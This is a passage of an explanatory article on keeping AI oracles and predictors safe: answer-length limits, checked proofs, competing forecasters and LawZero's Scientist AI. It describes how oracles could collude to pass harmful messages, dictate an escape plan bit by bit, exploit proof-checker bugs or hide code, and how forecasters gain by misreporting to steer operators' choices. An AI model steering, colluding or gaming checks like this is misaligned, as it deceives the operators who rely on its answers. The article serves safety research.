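No single term can be larger than the whole sum, so even the most harmful answer leads to harm with a probability of at most m × e. The limit also holds if the oracle knows more than the operators and picks a different answer in each situation, because the same reasoning applies to each situation and e is the average over all of them. When e is 0.001, the limits are:

| Answers on the list | Bits | Highest probability of harm |
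|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 32 | 5 | 3.2% |
| 512 | 9 | 51.2% |
| 1,024 | 10 | No useful limit, since m × e is above 100% |

Each extra bit doubles the limit. The oracle reaches that limit only if at most one answer is dangerous in each situation. If all 32 answers are equally risky, a hostile oracle's choice is no worse than a random one.

The calculation makes no assumption about how intelligent the oracle is, but it requires the operators to know e. To be 95% confident that e is below 0.001, they would need about 3,000 trials with random answers, none of which causes harm. Nobody would run such trials if the harm were a catastrophe, so in practice e would be somebody's estimate.

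The formula also explains why two small oracles can be more dangerous than one. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who consider any message of up to five bits safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The operators might ask Oracle A for the first five bits of the answer and Oracle B for the last five. Each oracle chooses from only 32 messages, but people read the two halves together, so there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. If a random combination leads to harm with probability 0.001, two oracles that cooperate face no useful limit.

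Oracles A and B have a reason to cooperate if the operators cannot score either half of the answer until they have both, because both oracles would then gain from a message that frees them. If the operators can check and reward A's half before they consult B, A gains nothing by starting a harmful message for B to finish. The full answer still carries ten bits, but B can raise the risk only to 3.2% as long as A's half is no more likely than a random one to begin a harmful message.

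### Related limits on control

The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a similar limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They measured control by how much a controller reduces a system's entropy, which is roughly the uncertainty about the system's final state. Each bit the controller learns about the system lets it reduce the entropy by at most one bit more than it could without observing the system.

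Here the operator is the controller, and the oracle's answer is what she learns. Suppose she has one attempt at a lock with 1,024 equally likely codes. A blind guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of opening it. An honest five-bit answer narrows the codes to 32, which raises her chance to 1 in 32. A short list of allowed answers therefore limits how much the oracle can help as well as how much it can harm.

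John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea to long chains of cause and effect in his 2022 post *Bits of Optimization Can Only Be Lost Over A Distance*. The post uses bits to measure how far a choice shifts the probabilities of events from what they would otherwise have been. If the oracle's choice shifts the probabilities of its answers by five bits, it can shift those of the manager's trades or the closing price by at most five bits, and noise along the way can only reduce that number.

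The *quantilizer*, a design by the researcher Jessica Taylor, allows a long list. It ranks the options and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the best one. The probability of harm is then at most e ÷ q. Always taking the best of m answers corresponds to q = 1/m, which gives m × e again. If the oracle ranks 1,024 answers and the operators' own program picks at random from the top 128, then q is 1/8 and the limit is 0.8%. That limit holds even if the oracle ranks the answers maliciously. The chosen answer is worse on average, because the program usually does not pick the best one.

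### Large decisions and repeated questions

The number of bits in an answer does not show how much depends on it. Suppose half of all new drugs are dangerous and a regulator approves a drug whenever the oracle answers yes. If the regulator tossed a coin instead, it would approve a dangerous drug in 25% of cases. A hostile oracle that recognised the dangerous drugs could say yes to all of them and raise this to 50%. This only doubles the risk, as the formula allows for a single bit, but it means the regulator approves every dangerous drug. A short list of possible answers offers real protection only where a random answer would almost always be harmless.

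Operators can also miscount the bits in a reply. If the oracle may decline to answer a yes-or-no question, it has three possible replies, which carry about 1.6 bits. If it answers yes or no but can choose which second within a minute to reply, it has 120 options, or nearly 7 bits. Operators can stop the timing from carrying information by releasing every reply at a fixed time after the question.

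The bits also add up with repeated use. A well-known argument against yes-or-no oracles is that they could answer honestly until people trusted them, then dictate a plan through later answers, one bit at a time. People could recover a 1,000-bit program, about 125 characters, by asking whether its first bit is 1, then its second, and so on.

Someone who wanted a dangerous program might ask such questions, and ordinary questions can have the same effect. If an engineer lets the oracle make ten successive choices between two options, the oracle has picked one of 1,024 designs, and the limit in the table no longer holds. Settling each reward before asking the next question removes the incentive to plan across questions. As with erasure events, this works only if training has produced an oracle that pursues reward only for the current question.

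### The search for good questions

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask the two kinds of oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, Wei Dai and William_S shared the $350 prize for low-bandwidth questions. Wei Dai proposed having the oracle predict crime, and William_S proposed having it critique plans.

An oracle limited to a short list of answers is well suited to critiquing plans. It needs only five bits to identify the weakest of a plan's 32 steps, and people can then examine that step themselves. A malicious oracle might still point to a sound step to distract them from a bad one. Oracles are harder to use for predicting crime, because a prediction turns out wrong if the police act on it and prevent the crime.

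cousin_it received another $150 for finding a flaw called the "bucket chain", which arises when the periods that oracles predict overlap. Suppose an oracle predicts what researchers will write next month, and by then they will have read another prediction of what people will write the month after. A message can pass back along such a chain from a date far beyond the range of any one forecast. A hostile AI that appeared in ten years might influence people today this way.

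### Oracles for mathematics

Operators can also allow long answers but restrict the oracle to a subject where a machine can check them. Mathematics suits this well because announcing that a theorem is true cannot make it true, and if a program scores the proofs, the score does not depend on what any reader believes.

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, treated computer algebra systems, which solve equations and work out integrals, as primitive mathematical oracles. These systems occasionally make elementary mistakes. For example, a system may give the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹ ÷ (n + 1), which fails when n is −1. It may also simplify a fraction before solving an equation and report a solution where the original fraction is undefined. Most users can tolerate these errors, but Sarma and Hay worried that a more capable AI could exploit such flaws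 to mislead people.

They proposed joining computer algebra to theorem provers, which accept a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms. In one of their examples, the theorem prover Isabelle and the algebra system Maple together prove that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 5, which neither could do alone. Isabelle sets up the argument from each number to the next, and Maple multiplies out (x + 1)⁵. But if Isabelle accepts Maple's algebra without checking it, the proof is only as reliable as Maple. A stricter system called HOLCAS proves each simplification correct before using it.

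When Sarma and Hay wrote, people had to write most formal proofs by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026, AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Sarma and Hay thought oracles built on natural language were poorly suited to rigorous analysis. Language models are still hard to analyse, but this is less of a problem if a separate program checks every step they write.

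### How mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code for the theorem prover Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day. Mathematicians accepted it the next day because Lean and several other programs had checked it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions:

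| Condition | How people checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had already vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves that exact statement | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The proof is valid | Lean's official checker and several independent ones accepted it |

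In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because a proof could otherwise include its conclusion as an extra axiom.

People had fixed the statement beforehand, so they only needed to learn whether the checkers accepted the proof, which is one bit of information. No amount of persuasive text in the 17 million lines could have affected someone who relied only on that verdict. But mathematicians also want to understand the new ideas in the proof, and for that they have to read much more than the verdict.

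### What a checker leaves open

A proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would come to light because the false version has no valid proof, but a misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove could go unnoticed.

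The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement was already in Mathlib. By contrast, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of the important ones. Readers can also misunderstand what the code released with a paper covers. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 mathematics papers in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

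A proof in ordinary language may also differ from its Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI can change the meaning of an argument while translating it into a form Lean accepts. They found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states, but the mismatch matters to someone who reads the written version to learn the method.

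The checker may contain bugs. In July 2026 a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which the proof assistant Lean accepted because of a bug in its checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof also passed a week-old version of an independent checker, nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. The developers had already fixed nanoda, and they released a fix for Lean one hour after receiving a short demonstration of the bug.

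A system trained to get proofs accepted has an incentive to find such bugs, since exploiting one can be much easier than proving a hard theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try this unless explicitly asked. Breitner nevertheless oversaw the creation of con-leche, a checker mathematically proven never to accept a contradiction, provided the set theory behind it is consistent. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), adds in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that bugs could remain in the software that compiles and runs con-leche, so Lean also includes a translation of the checker into another programming language.

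Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, so AI from the same company helped produce both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and one of the programs that accepted it. This resembles the problem of the two cooperating oracles. It is less worrying here because Lean's official checker verified con-leche's consistency proof, and because an independent human programmer wrote nanoda, which also accepted the proof of the hypothesis.

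Even running the check carries some risk, because compiling a Lean proof runs code that the AI wrote, and that code could in theory delete files or interfere with the result. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he therefore put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. Lean's reference manual recommends a stricter procedure for proofs from untrusted sources. A tool builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data and checks that data outside, where the original code can no longer affect anything. The final checks on the Riemann hypothesis also used such an export.

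If all these precautions work, people know that the theorem is true, but they still have to decide what to do with it. The boxed oracle's program for scheduling a hospital's operating theatres could come with a proof that it never books two operations in the same theatre at once, and still contain the hidden code that connects to the oracle's computer. To rule that out, the hospital would have to include "opens no connections" in the statement it wants proved, and it can add such conditions only for dangers it has thought of.

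A true answer can also be dangerous. A fast method for factoring large numbers would pass any checker, and people who read it could break much of the encryption used on the internet. An oracle that chooses which true theorems to prove can therefore steer its readers without telling them anything false. Operators can limit this by choosing the theorem themselves, as mathematicians did with the Riemann hypothesis, and by deciding who may read the proof before they request it from the oracle.

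## Competing forecasters who predict the result of each option

A doctor choosing between two drugs needs forecasts of how patients would fare, which a proof checker cannot provide. Her decision also changes what happens to them, so she could ask for a *conditional forecast*, a separate prediction for each action she might take. Climate scientists make such forecasts when they project temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. A counterfactual oracle in effect gives only one of these predictions, for the case where everyone ignores the oracle.

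*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows the benefit of predicting the result of each option with a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Infections are always few with distancing and many without it. As in the election where the result jumped, no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. The government then chooses distancing, and both statements are still true.

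This works because the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision:

forecast → distancing → infections

A forecast that affects the outcome only through the decision has no influence once the decision is fixed. Boeken and colleagues prove that someone who knows only the causal diagram can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if fixing the action removes every connection between forecast and outcome. A newspaper's forecast of the chance of a bank run with and without a central bank loan could fail this condition, because depositors would react to the printed numbers whatever the central bank did.

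### Choosing the action by misreporting it

Conditional forecasts create a new problem, which Othman and Sandholm described in 2010. *Joint Scoring Rules* retells their example, and its numbers can be applied to the doctor's choice. Suppose the first drug cures 50% of patients and the second cures 25%, and the doctor prescribes whichever has the higher forecast chance of a cure. The forecaster is scored with a strictly proper scoring rule, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

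If the forecaster is honest about both drugs, she prescribes the first, and the average score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

If it says that the first drug cures only 20%, she prescribes the second, and the average score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56.

The forecaster does better by misleading her, because the second drug usually fails, which makes its result easier to predict. The forecaster faces no penalty for the false forecast, since nobody takes the first drug. She could not detect the problem from her records, which would show a forecast of 25% and a cure rate of 25% for the second drug.

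Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can remove a single forecaster's incentive to misreport if the operator always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify in advance how good each one is. Boeken and colleagues find the same incentive with squared error, where misreporting improves the average score from −0.25 to about −0.19, so the problem is not specific to the logarithmic score.

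*Joint Scoring Rules* also describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A single unconditional forecast scores best at exactly 70%, so the unit withholds the care. With conditional forecasts, the forecaster does best by correctly reporting 90% without extra care and claiming that the risk with it is even higher. The patients again go without extra care, which makes their outcomes easier to predict, with an average squared error of 0.09 instead of 0.16.

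### Repairs that use one forecaster

The doctor could sometimes prescribe the drug that looks worse. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, prove that a strict incentive for honesty about every action requires her to give each one some chance of being taken. Suppose she follows the better forecast 99% of the time and divides each score by the probability of the choice she made. If S₁ and S₂ are the average scores for the two drugs, the forecaster expects

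0.99 × (S₁ ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × (S₂ ÷ 0.01) = S₁ + S₂.

The total doesn't depend on which drug she favours, so the forecaster cannot gain by influencing her. Reporting 20% for the first drug would only lower S₁ from −0.69 to −0.92.

But one patient in a hundred gets the drug she believes is worse. That may be tolerable in a trial of two similar drugs, but nobody would accept even a small chance of deliberately causing a catastrophe. Very small probabilities also slow training, as rare erasures do for a counterfactual oracle.

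Another fix is to reward the forecaster for good results as well as accuracy. It might earn 1 point for each cure, plus an accuracy score of at most 0.2. If it got the doctor to choose the second drug, it would lose an average of 0.25 points from cures, more than it could gain from accuracy. Boeken and colleagues prove that combining the two rewards works if the operator knows a minimum gap in value between the options. However, the operator then has to say how good each outcome is, which symmetric rules don't require. The forecaster also has an incentive to influence how the operator judges or records the outcomes. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests instead scoring forecasts of an observable stand-in for the results, so that the score does not depend on the decision.

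Even with several forecasters, one can still profit by lying to change which option is chosen. Chen and colleagues describe a company that uses a market of experts to choose between solar and wind power. Each expert is paid for improving on the previous forecast for the chosen option. Before the last expert reports, the forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

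### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's repair in *Joint Scoring Rules* is to have two equally informed forecasters report at the same time and reward each for beating the other:

A's reward = A's score − B's score
B's reward = B's score − A's score

Both forecasters are scored only on the action taken. If the doctor switches to a more predictable drug, both scores rise by the same amount, so the rewards stay the same. With more than two forecasters, each one's reward is its own score minus the average of the others'.

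The doctor also needs a rule for disagreements. In the main version, she believes the more favourable forecast for each drug. The table shows what happens when the forecasters misreport one drug and are honest about the other:

| Reports | Drug prescribed | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | First | 0 | 0 |
| Both say the first drug cures 20% | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Only A says the first drug cures 20% | First | −0.22 | 0.22 |
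| Both say the second drug cures 60% | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Only A says the second drug cures 60% | Second | −0.25 | 0.25 |

When both forecasters make the same false report, B can gain by switching to the truth. So those reports are not an *equilibrium*, a situation in which neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report.

The general proof uses the same idea. In any equilibrium both forecasters expect a reward of zero, because each can guarantee zero by copying the other and the two rewards always add up to zero. If false reports make some option look better than the best option really is, the operator takes it. One forecaster can then earn more than zero by switching to the truth about that option, because the other's exaggeration still gets it chosen. If both make the best option look worse than it is, either can earn more than zero by telling the truth about it and getting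 it chosen. The only equilibria left are those in which the operator takes the best option and both forecasters are honest about it.

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can work regardless of the operator's preferences. A system trained on accuracy alone is therefore unlikely to give honest conditional forecasts.

*Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson's longer account, applies the same scoring to a single public forecast. The newspaper would print one forecaster's estimate of the chance of a bank run. A rival would see that estimate and make its own forecast, which stays hidden until the outcome is known. The rival gains from any error in the printed number, so the first forecaster does best by choosing a fixed point, though not necessarily the one that saves the bank.

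### A test with simulated decisions

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights set the true probabilities. The simulated operator had randomly generated preferences and was more likely to take actions that looked better. Hudson deliberately let the forecasters improve their scores during training by steering the operator's choice as well as by becoming more accurate.

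A forecaster trained alone became the most accurate about the actions the operator took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the operator's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse the forecast for an action became, the more the forecaster gained by keeping the operator from taking it. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the operator's results both kept improving.

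A second experiment started with forecasters that had already learned to steer. Hudson compared removing the incentive to steer with two kinds of zero-sum training. The first, training against an identical copy, worked about as well as removing the incentive. The second used *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model. It reduced steering faster and further than removing the incentive did, perhaps because the more accurate forecast scored better when the operator took the action it described correctly.

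The results held up when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the number of forecasters and the way the operator combined their reports. But the operator in the main experiments gave every action some chance of being chosen, whereas the central theorem concerns an operator who always takes the best action. The forecasters were also small networks that could only report probabilities.

### Rivals who know less, and rivals who think alike

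The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. In Hudson's theory, averaging the forecasts also works when two forecasters share the same knowledge. But suppose B knows nothing and reports 50% for both drugs, and the doctor averages the two forecasts. If A is honest, the averages are 50% and 37.5%, she prescribes the first drug, and A earns zero. If A says that the first drug cures only 20%, its average falls to 35%. She then prescribes the second drug, and A earns about 0.13 because it knows more than B about that drug. A again has an incentive to steer her, but now towards the action its rival knows least about instead of the most predictable one.

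Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work when forecasters have private information, and now doubts that one exists. Similarly capable models might know enough of the same things to remove the incentive to steer, since each would have to guess where the other was weak. Hudson does not expect this to hold for very powerful models.

Two copies of one model would have the same knowledge, but competition gives them an incentive to be honest only if each treats its rival's forecast as fixed. A copy that assumes its rival will make the same forecast expects a reward of zero whatever it reports. Hudson's training method adjusts one forecast while holding the other fixed, which encourages each copy to treat its rival's forecast as fixed, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that a capable model reasons this way after training.

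If the forecasters care only about their scores, collusion is less of a threat than it was for the two oracles that could each supply half of a harmful message. Any gain for one forecaster is a loss for the other, so they can't both gain by colluding. In the drug example, either could score 0.22 by breaking an agreement to understate the first drug. But if training has given both forecasters some other goal, such as getting the doctor to use a particular company's drug, they can make the same false report and both score zero. The competition then protects the doctor only if one of them values the 0.22 more than that goal.

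The design also assumes that forecasters can affect the world only through their forecasts. A commenter on Hudson's account imagined an election that everyone expects Bob to win. A forecaster that could take other actions could bribe Bob to withdraw, then beat its rivals by predicting that Alice will win. Hudson agreed that the incentive would exist but replied that, by default, predictive models can only make predictions.

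### Honesty about the options nobody takes

Zero-sum scoring gives forecasters a strict incentive to be honest only about the action taken. For the other actions, an honest forecast scores the same as a range of false ones. If the second drug cures 25% of patients but the doctor prescribes the first, A can forecast almost any cure rate between about 8% and 50% for the second without losing points. If A went below 8%, B could claim that the second drug cures slightly more than half of patients. The doctor would then prescribe it, and B's exaggeration would still score better than A's forecast. The rule therefore limits the error, but a forecast of 10% would be of little use to someone who wants to learn about both drugs.

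This matters when developers use forecasts to train another AI system. They might have the system propose many actions and reward it based on each action's predicted result, even when nobody carries out the action. The system would then be trained on any errors in the forecasts.

One remedy is for the operator to choose an action on which the forecasters disagree whenever there is one. This makes honesty the only equilibrium for every action, but even tiny random errors in the forecasts would decide what she does. A more practical remedy is to choose at random among the options she finds acceptable. This gives two competing forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about all of those options, without her ever having to risk a disastrous one. With a single forecaster, she would have to include disastrous options in the random choice too.

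The options must be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant she would enjoy, the forecast can still influence what she orders there. Listing every dish would give her too many forecasts to read, but she can divide the list in half, ask how her meal would turn out if she continued with each half, keep the better half, and repeat. This method finds the best of 1,024 dishes in ten comparisons, and Hudson proves that it preserves the forecasters' incentives.

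### From equilibrium to trained models

In an equilibrium, forecasters already maximise their rewards, but training may not produce such forecasters. Hudson doubts that training only on past events can teach a model how to behave once its forecasts have consequences. Developers could add practice cases in which simple AI systems make decisions using the model's forecasts. The model might then learn to be honest only in cases that look like practice, though Hudson considers this a somewhat unnatural lesson.

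The closest later test with language models addresses the related question of how much detail a forecast should include. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software. The new system has a 20% chance of a major failure and a 5% chance of a minor one, while the old system has a 5% chance of a major failure and a 25% chance of a minor one.

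If a report combines both kinds into a single "failure" category, the new system looks safer, at 25% against 30%, and the company switches. If the report lists them separately, the company keeps the old system.

Hudson and colleagues have one AI propose a short list of outcomes and a second AI offer to split those outcomes further. Both AIs get more reward for simpler lists, but a split that changes the decision raises the second AI's reward and lowers the first's. The first AI therefore does best by proposing the shortest list for which no further split would change the decision. Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get such a list from a single AI.

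One experiment used competing language models to propose tests for computer code. A weaker model then judged which of two programs was better from a small set of those tests. Making the models compete, through either their instructions or their training, helped give the judge the few tests it needed. Success depended on choosing the right evidence to show, and anyone can run a proposed test. A forecast for a drug that nobody takes can't be checked that way, so the experiment leaves open whether competing language models would be honest about it.

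## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without regard to consequences

Scientist AI is a design for a predictor whose training leaves out what happens after someone reads its predictions. Zero-sum scoring, by contrast, still rewards forecasters for those later events and relies on a rival forecaster to cancel any gain from steering. Scientist AI comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI can be made safe if honesty can be built into it.

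*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in detail and gives a mathematical argument for its safety. The design consists of a dataset that separates facts from claims, a predictor trained on that dataset, and ordinary code that selects which predictions to release.

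### Learning from claims without believing them

A language model trained to continue text from the internet learns to imitate what people write, including their lies and attempts to persuade. Bengio and colleagues would first convert every source into one of two kinds of record, a step they call *contextualisation*. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proved theorems become factual statements. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the dataset could state that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but not that the Earth is actually doing so.

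The predictor then has to explain why each source said what it did, and it must always consider the possibility that the claim is true. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance that a supplement cures headaches, and the manufacturer's website says that it does. The manufacturer would probably say so anyway, with a chance of 95% if the supplement works and 90% if it doesn't. The claim therefore hardly changes the estimate:

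0.1 × 0.95 ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90) ≈ 10.5%.

A careful trial is better evidence. If a favourable result had an 80% chance when the supplement works and a 5% chance when it doesn't, that result would raise the estimate from 10% to 64%.

Statisticians call a probability updated in this way a *Bayesian posterior*. The predictor, Q, should approximate the posterior for any question people might ask:

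Pₙ(statement) = P₀(statement, given Dₙ).

P₀ is the initial beliefs, which favour simple explanations, and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records. The training error is zero only if Q gives the same probabilities as Pₙ for every question. An honest predictor, in this sense, reports those probabilities regardless of the effects of reporting them. It can still be wrong if the data are sparse or misleading.

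Nobody can calculate Pₙ exactly for questions of any complexity, so a neural network, Q, approximates it. A second component, the *Explainer*, suggests intermediate statements such as "the trial had no control group", and Q gives each one a probability that feeds into the final answer. The safety argument relies on training with contextualised data, so the network would not start out as an existing language model.

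LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this also removes the pressure towards sycophancy. If a user writes "I believe my restaurant will succeed", the predictor learns something about the user's beliefs but is not rewarded for agreeing with the user.

### What the training forbids

An accurate predictor can have a reason to steer events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and throws the match to make his prediction come true. *Consequence-invariant training* aims to keep a predictor from learning to do this. No part of the training may reward, penalise or select a predictor for the actual effects of releasing its answers, or for effects that developers expect or want.

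The rule forbids several common practices:

- Retraining a predictor on whether its own published forecasts came true, as FutureWorld does.
- Rewarding it for users' approval, or even for preventing harm.
- Keeping whichever saved version proved most accurate after release. Developers may compare versions only on the fixed dataset.

The ban on choosing versions by their accuracy after release is the hardest to accept. If version 4 forecasts elections better than version 5 once both are in use, the developer is not allowed to go back to version 4 on that basis, because some of its success may have come from influencing voters. Developers can include events after release in a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as evidence about the world.

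In a causal diagram of Scientist AI, the answer still affects the world through the operator, but no arrow leads from those effects back to the score. A counterfactual oracle also removes that link, but it does so by scoring only answers that nobody reads, so its operators have to give up some answers. Scientist AI's operators can read every answer, but the predictor can't learn from its mistakes until the next training run.

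Bengio and colleagues also express the rule as a symmetry. If two futures were equally likely given the past, swapping them should make no difference to how training treats a predictor. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward move makes itself true. A predictor steering the number towards 5 would forecast 75% whenever the number was below 5, including at 3 and at −3. But under the symmetry, a predictor that forecasts 75% at 3 must forecast 25% at −3, so it cannot carry out this plan. It could still push the number towards 0 from both sides, because that plan is unchanged by swapping up and down. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the situation has.

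### Predicting the effects of its own answers

A predictor that ignored its own influence would be wrong about bank runs. Scientist AI's training therefore includes hypothetical questions about its answers, such as how likely a run would be if the newspaper printed a 30% chance:

Q(run, given do(print 30%)).

Here *do* means that somebody sets the printed number from outside. If the predictor treated the number as ordinary evidence, a printed 90% might raise its estimate of the chance that the bank was already in trouble. As an intervention, the number can change only the predictor's estimates of what happens afterwards.

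For the bank in the earlier example, the right answer is 24.6% if the newspaper prints 30%, and 77.2% if it prints 75%. If it prints 10%, 60% or 90%, the right answer is the printed number, because these are the fixed points.

Training doesn't reward the predictor for making any of these outcomes happen. Its error depends on how closely each hypothetical answer matches the posterior, and it doesn't choose which number to print. The newspaper's AI in the earlier example both made the prediction and chose which number to print, so it could raise its score by choosing a forecast that was easier to get right.

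The predictor would have to learn about these effects before anyone had acted on its forecasts. It could learn from how depositors reacted to earlier warnings, and developers could add small artificial cases to its training data in which a forecast changes the result. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview LawZero published four months before the safety argument, describes getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions as an open problem.

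Separate code chooses the report, which partly addresses the worry from the Predict-O-Matic debate that a model trained on past events might start steering after release. But a network that had learned a goal of its own could still distort its answers to the hypothetical questions, and the code would then choose a bad report.

### The code that decides what to release

That code is called the *scaffold*, and people can read and audit it. It looks for a number q that would still be right after its release:

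q = Q(event, given do(release q)).

If no such number exists, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. In the earlier election example, the candidate gets 60% if the forecast is 50% or lower and 40% otherwise, so the scaffold would announce 50% and miss by ten points.

Before releasing the number, the scaffold runs a check called the *guardrail*, in which the predictor estimates how likely the release is to cause a harm the designers have specified. In a hypothetical example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the prediction.

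The guardrail compares the risk with and without the answer, using log-odds:

rise = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] − ln[p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)],

where p is the chance of harm if the scaffold releases the answer and p₀ the chance if it doesn't. If p₀ were 1% in the toxin example, the rise would be −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75. The scaffold withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold, α. This measure is strict about rare disasters, because doubling a risk from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as raising it from 33% to 50%.

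The check assumes that saying nothing is the safe choice, which isn't always true. A doctor who asks about a drug interaction and gets no reply may prescribe the drug anyway. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. If α is 0.01 and a thousand answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.009, every answer passes. If the increases added together, they would total 9, enough to raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 0.8%. Oberman's model showed the same weakness in checks that examine one message at a time. The safety argument therefore uses a separate limit, A, on the extra risk from all the answers together. Anyone using the system would still have to work out how the risks of individual answers combine.

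### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the predictor, so it fails if the predictor consistently understates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than A compared with releasing nothing. Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

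They define the two factors by sorting all possible predictors into bands with nearly equal training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million at every stage of training.

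The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C times what it was before, so it is at most C × R. The overall share is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed C × R either. Whether the bound is useful depends on how small the two factors are, and here the support is weaker:

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| The probability is at most C × R | Proved, if C is finite and training reaches only predictors that were possible at the start |
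| The ideal posterior, Pₙ, is consequence-invariant | Proved within the mathematical model |
| R is small | Argued |
| C is small | Argued |
| With Pₙ as the predictor, the total extra risk would stay below A | Assumed |
| Training brings the predictor close to Pₙ on the questions people ask | Assumed |

The argument about R is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and suppose that harming 100 users would require it to wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be

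0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

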